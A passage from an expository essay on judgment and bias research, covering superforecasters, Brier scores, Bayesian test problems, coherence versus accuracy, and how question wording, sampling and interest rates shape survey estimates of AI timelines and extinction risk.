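Differences in schooling can produce a gap between countries even if culture has no effect. Suppose that a bias is 0.4 standard deviations weaker among graduates than among other people, and that 60% of adults in one country are graduates and 10% in another. The average bias will then differ between the countries by

(0.60 − 0.10) × 0.4 = 0.2 standard deviations

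A researcher who tests only graduates in both countries will not find this difference, and may conclude that the bias is universal because she left out the people who would have shown the difference.

Some evidence suggests that people within a country differ this much. Henrich and colleagues report that Americans without a college education are less individualistic than American undergraduates and conform more readily, which makes them more like East Asian samples. They also cite a review of more than 7,000 studies, which found that effects differed in direction or size between students and other adults for about half of the phenomena. But few of these phenomena were errors in judging probabilities.

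The evidence on choices under risk is mixed. In Ruggeri's 2020 study, no demographic characteristic consistently predicted people's answers. The team didn't measure numeracy (skill with numbers and probabilities), but they compared their results with a study by Millroth and colleagues in one country, where nearly 75% of participants had low numeracy. People in that study most often gave two pairs of answers that only prospect theory could explain, compared with five in Ruggeri's sample. The less numerate sample fitted the theory less well, which is a little surprising. These participants may have had weaker biases or answered more randomly. L'Haridon and Vieider found that cognitive ability mainly affected how people responded to probabilities, which is where numeracy should matter most.

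Before their 61-country study, Ruggeri and colleagues predicted that discounting would vary more within countries than between them. The same pattern is plausible for many biases. To show that education or numeracy is the reason, researchers would need to measure both in every country and recruit a different kind of sample, probably in person, that includes people with little schooling as well as graduates.

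The shortage of less educated participants matters less when the findings are applied to professionals. An online sample of Chinese graduates is a poor guide to how Chinese farmers judge risks but a better one to how Chinese doctors and civil servants do, because they also went to university. Direct tests of officials outside the West would be better, but the most detailed comparison of legislators with citizens used legislators from Belgium, Canada and Israel.

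## Do trained forecasters and superforecasters escape the classic biases?

Doctors, civil servants and other graduates have some expertise, but researchers rarely recruit them for having shown unusually good judgment. Superforecasters, who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of forecasting tournaments about world events, are an exception. They do better than other forecasters and than students on several laboratory problems, though most still get the mammography problem wrong.

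### How the Good Judgment Project chose superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the American intelligence community ran tournaments in which university teams competed to forecast world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and asked them, for example, how likely Silvio Berlusconi was to leave office before 2012. They could revise their answers until each question closed.

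The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a person gave and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for any that didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, and so a 10% chance of not happening. Her score is

If it happens: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

If it doesn't: (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

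Scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Someone who says 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely should expect to score 0.42 if she says 70%, and 0.50 if she says 90%.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe how they picked the first superforecasters. After a year, they took the five best performers from each of the project's 12 experimental groups and put these 60 people into five elite teams.

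Forecasters who come top in one year through luck should fall back towards the average in the next, but the superforecasters didn't. Midway through a question's life, their second-year scores averaged 0.19 (lower is better), compared with 0.28 for trained forecasters in ordinary teams and 0.39 for untrained people working alone. The superforecasters' scores reflect teamwork and effort as well as the ability that got them selected, because they now had excellent teammates and made 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Luck still played some part, since about 30% of superforecasters lost that status from one year to the next, according to Commoncog, a blog that summarises the book *Superforecasting*.

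### An hour of training

The project also tested whether ordinary volunteers could learn to forecast better. It randomly assigned newcomers to a course of less than an hour or to no training. The course warned them about overconfidence, confirmation bias and base-rate neglect. It also taught them to average several estimates and to start from a comparison class, a set of similar past events that shows how often such events happen.

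Among people who worked alone, those who took the course had better Brier scores than the untrained group in all four years, by a modest 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. Midway through the first year's questions, the average score was 0.40 without training and 0.36 with it. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would score 0.40 by giving the outcome that occurred a probability of about 55%, and 0.36 by giving it about 58%.

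Even so, this is much better evidence for training than a test given just after a workshop, because the forecasts concerned real events and the benefit lasted through tournaments of eight to ten months. But the participants were unusually keen, and the analysis excluded anyone who had answered 30 questions or fewer, so a company that makes all its staff take the course might see a smaller improvement.

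It is less clear which part of the course helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were more accurate, while those that cited reviewing past mistakes were less accurate. Reviewing mistakes probably didn't cause the lower accuracy, since people tend to do it after a bad forecast. The result for comparison classes could also be misleading if careful people are more likely to use them.

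### Does training remove bias or noise?

The project's researchers had designed the course to reduce biases, so they assumed that this was how it worked. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, tested that explanation with a model that traces forecasting errors to bias, noise and a lack of information about the outcome. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low, and noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to what happens.

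They illustrate the difference with forecasters who have to say how likely two tosses of a fair coin are to give two heads. The Brier scores below follow from their example.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.375 |
| Has information: sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |
| Is biased: thinks heads has a 60% chance | Always 36% | 0.40 |
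| Is noisy: mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0% or 50% | 0.50 |

The noisy forecaster's answers average 25%, which is exactly right, yet she scores worse than the biased one.

For real events, the model assumes that an event happens if a hidden quantity *Z\** is above zero. A forecaster bases her probability on *Z*, her own imperfect reading of that quantity. The three components are then

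Bias = average of *Z* − average of *Z\**

Information = covariance of *Z* and *Z\** (how far they move together)

Noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z\**

Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so Satopää and colleagues estimated them from many people's forecasts on many questions. They used forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known, on questions open for at most 180 days. They reworded the outcomes so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Change occurred about a fifth of the time, and most groups overestimated how likely it was.

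The table shows how much each component contributed to better accuracy, as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

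On these estimates, training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, but "bias" has a narrower meaning in the model than it usually has in psychology. Suppose a forecaster says 95% when she should say 80%, and 5% when she should say 20%. Psychologists count this overconfidence as a bias, but because her errors go in both directions, they count mostly as noise in the model. In the 2014 study, Mellers and colleagues found that untrained forecasters were more overconfident than trained ones, so some of the noise that training reduced may have been overconfidence.

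The model's noise doesn't entirely cancel out across people either, because a low probability has more room to rise than to fall. Under the model's estimates for untrained individuals, noise alone would raise the average forecast of change from about 19% to 26%.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) report in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simply averaging several people's answers also works almost entirely by reducing noise. An organisation that already averages many forecasts may therefore gain less from training each forecaster than the results for individuals suggest. Teamwork did more than training to stop people overestimating change, perhaps because the project told its teams to question one another's views.

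Superforecasters had little bias as the model defines it, but about ten days before a question closed, they tended to put the chance of change too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were trying to win the tournament. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance can report 0.5% and gain a tiny advantage each time it doesn't happen, at the risk of a large penalty when it does. If so, the error came from the tournament's incentives rather than the forecasters' beliefs.

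### Superforecasters and the mammography problem

Superforecasters are accurate in tournaments, but tournament scores don't measure whether they would avoid the errors that psychologists find in the laboratory. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested this with two online surveys, six months apart. They compared superforecasters with regular forecasters from the same tournaments and with undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania.

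The second survey contained the mammography problem and four others that require Bayes' theorem:

- **Engine parts.** Ten parts in 1,000 have a crack. A device detects 9 of those 10, and wrongly reports a crack in 10 of the other 990. How likely is a part that fails the test to be cracked?
- **Die and urns.** Sue rolls a die and draws a ball from urn A if she gets a 1, and from urn B otherwise. Two thirds of the balls in A are black, compared with one third in B. She draws a black ball. How likely is it that she used A?
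- **Biscuits.** Fred picks one of two jars at random and takes a plain biscuit from it. Three quarters of the biscuits in jar 1 are plain, and half of those in jar 2. How likely is it that he picked jar 1?
- **HIV.** Of 1,000 people, 10 have HIV and all of them test positive, as do 40 of the others. How likely is someone with a positive test to have HIV?

Mellers and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was within one percentage point of the right one.

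| Problem | Right answer | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 7.8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Engine parts | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Die and urns | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Biscuits | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did significantly better than regular forecasters on all five problems and, on average, answered correctly about twice as often, but they were still wrong about half the time. They found the HIV problem much easier than the mammography problem, so the way a problem presents its numbers seems to matter to them, as it does to students.

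Superforecasters who got a problem wrong missed by about as much as other people who got it wrong. On the mammography problem, their average error was 44 percentage points, compared with 52 for regular forecasters and 47 for undergraduates. Mellers and colleagues conclude that more superforecasters knew or applied Bayes' theorem, but that those who didn't were just as wrong as everyone else. If so, superforecasters don't have a better general sense of base rates that helps them when they can't do the calculation.

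That conclusion is a little too strong for the data. Only about 40 superforecasters got the mammography problem wrong, so their true average error could plausibly be 20 points smaller than that of regular forecasters. The comparison is also between the weaker 60% of superforecasters and the weaker 82% of regular forecasters, which makes the superforecasters look worse.

### Choosing which evidence to look at

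Superforecasters had a smaller and less consistent advantage on the first survey's problems about choosing evidence. One problem tested congruence bias, a preference for evidence likely to confirm the leading hypothesis over more informative evidence. In it, a patient has an 80% chance of one invented disease and a 20% chance of another. One test is positive for 90% of people with the more likely disease and 20% of those without it. The other test is positive for 90% of people with the *less* likely disease and 10% of those without it.

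The alternative test is better, and 77% of superforecasters chose it, compared with 63% of regular forecasters and 54% of undergraduates. But choosing the worse test would make little difference here. A doctor who treats whichever disease is more likely after the result would treat the right disease in 90% of patients with the better test and 88% with the worse one.

Another problem tested the information bias, which is wanting more information even when it can't change the decision. A patient has an 80% chance of "globoma", and otherwise has one of two other diseases. A scan can tell those two apart but gives no information about globoma. Whatever the result, globoma remains the most likely disease and the treatment stays the same, so the scan is pointless. Superforecasters rejected the scan 71% of the time, regular forecasters 63% and undergraduates 38%. Superforecasters did not clearly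 do better than regular forecasters.

The weakest result came from a problem about an intercepted message. Participants had to decide whether the Red or the Blue team had sent it, knowing that it used a certain cipher and a low radio frequency. They could choose two of four records to see, each showing how often one team used that cipher or that frequency. Learning that Red often uses the cipher helps little without knowing how often Blue does, so the useful choice is to look up the same feature for both teams.

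Only 41% of superforecasters chose a useful pair, compared with 36% of regular forecasters and 32% of undergraduates, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Two of the six possible pairs are useful, so choosing at random would succeed 33% of the time. Most superforecasters therefore failed to look for the comparison they needed, although comparing explanations is a large part of forecasting.

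The study can't show why superforecasters did better where they did. Regular forecasters had received no training and worked alone, while superforecasters worked in elite teams. About two thirds of superforecasters had postgraduate degrees, and some had studied statistics. Teaching, practice or the ability that got them selected could account for the gap.

The people who replied may not have been typical either. In the first survey, 69% of the superforecasters and 48% of the regular forecasters responded. In the second, the response rates were 52% and 47%, which left only 67 superforecasters for the Bayesian problems. If people who enjoy probability puzzles were more likely to take part, the results overstate how well forecasters in general would do.

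The surveys also covered only a few of the classic biases, leaving out anchoring, framing, sunk costs and status quo bias. Superforecasters' skill with probabilities is a poor predictor of how they would respond to those, because when officials in Britain's aid ministry discussed problems in pairs, they improved on other tasks but framing still largely affected their answers.

### Can people be incoherent and accurate?

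All these problems test whether people's answers follow the laws of probability, but a forecaster's job is to be right about the world. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue that psychologists have put too much weight on coherence. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is coherent but badly wrong. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that it does and a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent, because the numbers add up to more than 100%, but she is far closer to the truth.

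We can compare the two kinds of mistake using their Brier scores. The coherent denier scores 1.96, almost the worst possible, while the incoherent believer scores about 0.0001. Incoherence does worsen the score, but by much less than being confidently wrong. Someone who gives a party a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning scores 0.52 whatever happens, compared with 0.50 for giving each a 50% chance.

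Arkes and colleagues also searched for evidence that incoherence makes people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. In theory, inconsistent preferences make people easy to exploit. Suppose a woman prefers lottery ticket A to ticket B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader could sell her B for $5, swap it for A, which she prefers, and then buy A back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer and without a ticket.

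Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on inconsistencies of this general kind, but only four tested whether people lost money because of them. In those four, trading quickly reduced the inconsistencies or their cost. In one, the share of inconsistent choices fell from a third to less than 5% after nine rounds. Arkes and colleagues also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of harm, and thought only one of the ten suggested studies was worth a closer look. They acknowledge that the lack of evidence of costs doesn't show there are none, since hardly anyone had looked.

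Some apparent inconsistencies are also sensible. A polite guest may leave the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two. This breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, under which adding a second apple shouldn't turn a preference for nothing into a preference for an apple. The rule doesn't account for the guest's wish to leave something for others.

The most direct evidence that coherent beliefs need not be accurate comes from Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), who studied beliefs about a screening test for prostate cancer. As Arkes and colleagues describe it, 125 academics, nearly all economists, estimated the base rate, the test's error rates and the chance of cancer after a positive result. The consistency of their estimates with each other had zero correlation with how well those estimates matched the medical evidence, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate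 beliefs.

Mellers and colleagues found that people whom the Good Judgment Project had selected for accuracy were also more coherent on most of the tests, which suggests that the two skills are at least sometimes related. They also cite studies in which giving more weight to the forecasts of people who had done well on coherence tests improved the accuracy of the combined forecast by more than 30% over a simple average.

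Coherence therefore seems to help identify who will forecast well, at least in groups whose members differ widely in skill. The evidence doesn't show that making people more coherent would make them more accurate, because intelligence or a course in statistics could improve both. The result for economists also doesn't rule out a modest relationship. With 125 people, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.17, and Mellers and colleagues' measures of good judgment had an average correlation of only 0.20 with one another.

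Coherence matters most when the starting numbers are right. If 1% of women in a group have cancer and the test has the stated error rates, a doctor who puts the chance of cancer after a positive test at 75% instead of 7.8% is both inconsistent and wrong about her patients. The economists had to supply the numbers themselves, so they could combine them correctly and still get a wrong answer.

### Scope sensitivity and longer forecasts

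Forecasters show scope sensitivity if their probabilities respond properly to the length of a period or the size of a quantity. This test of coherence is especially relevant to long-range forecasts. Suppose a government has a 15% chance of falling within three months and the risk stays constant. Its chance of falling within six months is then 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. A forecaster who says 15% for both periods has ignored the extra three months.

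Mellers and colleagues list scope sensitivity among the skills that superforecasters acquired. For example, in the first tournament, forecasters were asked on 1 September 2011 whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the rate at which such confrontations occurred in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the time remaining shrank. If the daily risk was constant, the chance would have fallen to about 4% with 20 days left.

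On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams averaged a very poor 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Lowering the estimate was reasonable, but it badly hurt their scores here, which is why researchers need many questions to measure forecasting skill.

The project's questions were open for 102 days on average and never for much more than a year, so it did not directly test how well superforecasters predict events decades away. Some of their habits should still help. Using comparison classes and staying sensitive to scope are, if anything, more important over longer periods, when there is less specific news to go on. In Satopää and colleagues' model, reducing bias also mattered more 60 days before the answer was known than closer to the date.

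Other advantages of superforecasters depend on questions resolving soon. Superforecasters kept revising their answers as news came in, which is of little use to someone who needs a forecast for 2050 now. In the first week of a question, their average score of 0.25 was 38% better than that of trained teams, and by the last week their average of 0.07 was 56% better. Their relative lead was smaller when the outcome was further away. That comparison covers only weeks or months and may not hold over decades, but it gives no reason to assume that the whole lead would survive.

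Tournament scores are also a weak test of judgment about very unlikely events, such as the catastrophes that people sometimes ask superforecasters to assess. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but this worsens her Brier score by only 0.00016 on average. Saying 70% when the true chance is 60% worsens it by 0.02, over 100 times as much. A person could therefore become a superforecaster while being badly wrong about small probabilities, even on questions that resolve within months.

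## What do the answers of AI researchers, forecasters and legislators about AI risk show?

People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe get none of the feedback that weather forecasters do, and many have to choose between very small probabilities. Several surveys have randomly varied their questions to test whether wording changes the answers, and it sometimes shifts them by decades. Other differences look like framing effects but arise because the questions were about different events. No survey has shown that either the people who are worried about AI or those who are not are the biased ones.

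### Two ways to ask for a date

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers from its October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047.

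Half of the participants answered fixed-years questions, giving the probability that machines would reach this point within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The rest answered fixed-probabilities questions, giving the number of years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A coherent person's answers don't depend on the format. Someone who gives a 50% chance within 20 years should also say that the chance reaches 50% in 20 years.

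The 50% point was 34 years away with the fixed-years questions and 17 years away with the fixed-probabilities questions. Respondents were randomly assigned to a format, and both formats described the same event, so the difference is a framing effect. Fixed-years questions had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts, so Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the two equal weight in the survey's preprint. That is a sensible compromise, but the resulting date could still be wrong. It is also unclear why the two formats produce different dates. The years listed in the fixed-years questions might act as anchors, for example. If so, a survey that listed 5, 10 and 20 years should produce earlier dates.

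The effect may not appear in every forecast about AI. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues used both formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive or feel (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). When they gave researchers dates, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2034 and 70% by 2100. When they gave researchers probabilities, the median dates were 2030 for 10%, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%.

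The researchers' median probability for 2100 was 70% in one question format and 90% in the other. One possible reason is that people who received the fixed-probabilities questions couldn't answer "never". Researchers on average gave a 29% chance that AI would never have subjective experience, and someone who believes that can't name a year by which the chance of AI having it reaches 90%. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the formats. This doesn't prove that the formats are equivalent, but it is a good reason not to assume that one of them always doubles the predicted wait.

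### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asked other participants when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Because occupations consist of tasks, the predicted date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but in every survey it was more than fifty years later.

AI Impacts published the December 2024 survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the survey's main results, and the table compares them with those of earlier surveys.

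| Survey | 50% chance of automating every task | 50% chance of automating every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

This difference is much larger than the effect of the answer format, but it may not be purely a framing effect, because the two sets of questions differed in several ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem further away.

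Some participants may also have misread the question. Grace and colleagues suggest that people might include physical work when they think of an occupation but not when they think of a task. Participants might also have predicted when employers would replace workers, although the question told them to consider only whether machines could do the work. People who made either mistake may have given a good answer to a different question.

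The survey therefore shows that the two sets of questions produce very different dates, but not why. To find out, researchers would need to change one feature at a time, for example by leaving out the questions about particular jobs.

A single median year gives a misleading impression of what researchers expect. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the survey questions about tasks and occupations and recommends quoting a range instead. In its analysis, researchers give full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

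### Four questions about a very bad outcome

Each participant in the 2023 survey also received one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| Question | Median answer | Share who answered at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

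People gave lower answers to the 100-year question than to the general question. This isn't an error, because a time limit can't make an event more likely. A reader makes this point in the discussion of *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, but finds it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away.

The answers to the question about control are harder to explain, because their median was twice that of the general question. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. People sometimes judge a specific story more likely than the broader event that includes it, and that may have happened here. But the evidence is weak, because the shares who answered at least 10% differ by only 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 9 points.

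The median doubled because people tend to choose round numbers. Many answered 5% or 10%, and few answered 7% or 8%, so the median often jumps from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 10% or more rises from slightly under half to slightly over half. The same thing seems to have happened between surveys. According to Portfolio, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so it would be misleading to say that researchers had become twice as worried.

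Another question in the 2023 survey, put to every respondent, gives better evidence of a framing effect. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day be able to do every task, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was the example given for "extremely bad". The mean for that outcome was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the general extinction question. If anything, it should have been higher, because respondents had to assume that the machines would exist and could also count disasters other than extinction.

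Researchers may have given the worst outcome a lower probability because they also had to assign probabilities to four others. Some might also think that losing power to machines wouldn't be extremely bad. The median answer was 5% for both questions, so the difference comes mainly from researchers who gave high probabilities.

Other surveys seem to contradict these results because their questions are different. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which she may think is already happening.

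### Who answers the survey

Differences between groups can also come from who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard discussion of the subject. Before the event began, their mean answer to a question about extinction was 50.5%. They also answered more than two years after the AI researchers did, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and saw a slightly different question. The gap of 34 percentage points between the two groups therefore doesn't show that the audience was prone to panic or that the researchers were complacent.

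AI Impacts contacted everyone who had published at its chosen venues, so it didn't rely on people who had sought out the subject. But the response rate was only 15% in 2023, according to its *FAQ*, and 10% in 2024, according to Portfolio. In 2024, 51% of those who answered an extinction question put the probability at 10% or more. If researchers who held that view were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, the true share would be 34%.

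Nobody knows whether researchers' opinions affected whether they replied. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare had responded at similar rates in 2023, but they couldn't compare the opinions of people who answered with those of people who didn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in 2024, because those companies now publish less.

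### When a percentage isn't a probability

People who report a survey can also misread its answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. It asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid AI progress) as the closest match to the world. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's summary of the panel's early results, originally reported this predicted share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

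A predicted vote share can't be converted into a probability without more information. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of panelists to exaggerate it and choose the rapid scenario. She would answer 23%, although she gives that scenario no chance. Another expert might see a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panelist will choose the rapid scenario, and expect nobody to choose it otherwise. His average prediction would also be 23%. The Institute corrected the text after readers pointed out the problem.

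The panel's experts disagreed a great deal about AI, but their profession explained little of the disagreement. The Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in 408 pairs of forecasts and found significant differences in 32 of them, or 7.8%, when about 5% would be significant by chance. This gives little support to the popular explanation that employees of AI companies believe their own industry's publicity while economists are too sceptical. However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the results are weaker evidence about those companies' staff.

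Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers on most questions, but where they differed, superforecasters tended to expect less progress. The public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the questions.

Some of these forecasts already look too cautious. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the organisation behind the test then declared that part saturated.

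### Experts, superforecasters and very small probabilities

In 2022, the Institute brought superforecasters and experts together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts about threats to humanity, argued about them in teams and revised them. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. The experts' figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 10%, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

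These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 5% in the AI Impacts survey, whose question had no deadline and included a severe loss of human power. But the superforecasters and experts in the tournament answered the same question in the same format, so its wording can explain the gap between them only if it influenced the two groups differently.

Superforecasters' record of accuracy is a reason to take their answer seriously, but tournament scores are a weak test of how well people judge probabilities this small. Many superforecasters do well on laboratory probability problems, but those problems supply the base rates, and nobody has a base rate for extinction by AI.

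Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the response format. In surveys of American college graduates, the Institute asked some people for percentages, and their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was a few percent. It asked others for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, and showed them examples of other unlikely events, and their median was far below one in a million. The format can therefore shift estimates by much more than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

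It is hard to say which group was closer to the truth. People who answer in percentages may treat 1% as the smallest possible answer, although it is a very large probability for the end of humanity. The examples may have helped the other group think about small risks, or they may have acted as anchors that pulled the answers down. The respondents were neither AI experts nor trained forecasters, who are more used to working with small probabilities.

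In 2025, the Institute scored the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters generally more than experts. For example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%.

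These mistakes are weaker evidence of a general bias than their number suggests. Forecasts about several mathematics and language tests can all fail for the same reason, for example because forecasters didn't expect larger models to improve so quickly. In 2016, AI researchers apparently made the opposite mistake and expected progress on some tasks too soon. Grace and colleagues compared predictions for 18 tasks that had appeared in the surveys since then and found that the expected date had moved later for 15 of them.

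The results also do not settle the disagreement about extinction. They give superforecasters a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, so those who gave low estimates mainly because they expected it later should raise them. Superforecasters who expected powerful AI but thought that people would control it have less reason to change their estimates. Across all the forecasts that the Institute scored, neither group was clearly more accurate, and people more worried about extinction did about as well as those less worried.

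### Legislators and automated nuclear weapons

Politicians will make many of the decisions about AI, but researchers have run few experiments on AI with them. In one, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz gave 117 members of the British Parliament a hypothetical crisis in which Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons. In some versions, an automated system would carry out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Out of the Loop* that such threats can be more credible, because a leader who has handed the decision to a machine can't easily back down. The legislators' answers supported this, as did those of two samples of the British public.

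This shows that automation can change how legislators judge a threat, but it doesn't show a bias. A threat that nobody can call off may be more dangerous to ignore, so a legislator who becomes more willing to back down could be reasoning well. To test for bias, the researchers would have had to vary something that shouldn't matter, such as whether the text described a 5% chance of an accidental launch or a 95% chance of none.

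The sample is large for a study of politicians, but still small. Even if the experiment had only two versions of the crisis, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them would be about 0.36 standard deviations. As in Kertzer's collection of experiments, similar results for politicians and the public are weak evidence that the two groups respond equally strongly.

### What interest rates can reveal

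Surveys don't reward people for being right about the distant future, whereas investors can lose a lot of money by being wrong. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish therefore look at interest rates. They argue that real rates (interest rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect AI to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone.

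The reason is that both outcomes make saving less attractive. A person who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 has little reason to go without something today in order to have more then. Someone who expects to be dead has even less. If many people save less and try to borrow more, borrowers have to offer higher rates. A standard approximation is

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction and *g* is the growth of consumption. The parameter *γ* measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people become richer. The table sets *ρ* to 1% and *γ* to 1.

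| What investors expect | Yearly chance of extinction | Growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| A boom caused by AI | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| A 50% chance of extinction within 10 years | 6.9% | 2% | 9.9% |
| A 5% chance of extinction within 100 years | 0.05% | 2% | 3.05% |

Chow and colleagues observed that long-term real interest rates were far too low for investors to be expecting either a boom or a catastrophe soon. Their argument is much less informative about modest risks, because a 5% chance of extinction over a century adds only 0.05 percentage points to the rate, and an ordinary change in government borrowing could easily hide that. Low interest rates are therefore compatible with the median answer in the AI Impacts survey.

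Bond prices also reflect what investors expect, which may not be what will happen. If investors are wrong, the price will correct only if someone who knows better can profit from their mistake. A trader who expects a boom could sell borrowed long-term bonds and buy them back for less when interest rates rise. But the bet might take years to pay off, and, as in other kinds of arbitrage, she could run out of money first. Even if she wins, she may receive the money when everyone is rich and extra money matters less to her.

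Betting on extinction is harder, because nobody can collect the winnings afterwards. The trader makes money only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to sell. She could borrow money and spend it before the end, but lenders will want collateral and regular payments. A few people who correctly expect extinction would therefore have little effect on interest rates, although the effect could be large if most wealthy savers agreed with them.

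### When is bias a good explanation of someone's view?

In the 2023 survey, 55% of the AI researchers who answered a question about other people's concerns thought these came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet about half of researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something similar. People can easily assume that those who disagree with them are mistaken, and they can find many possible explanations for the mistake in the literature on bias.

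In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone. A critic might say that Irving anchored on the high estimates of people he works with. To support that claim, the critic would need evidence on four points.

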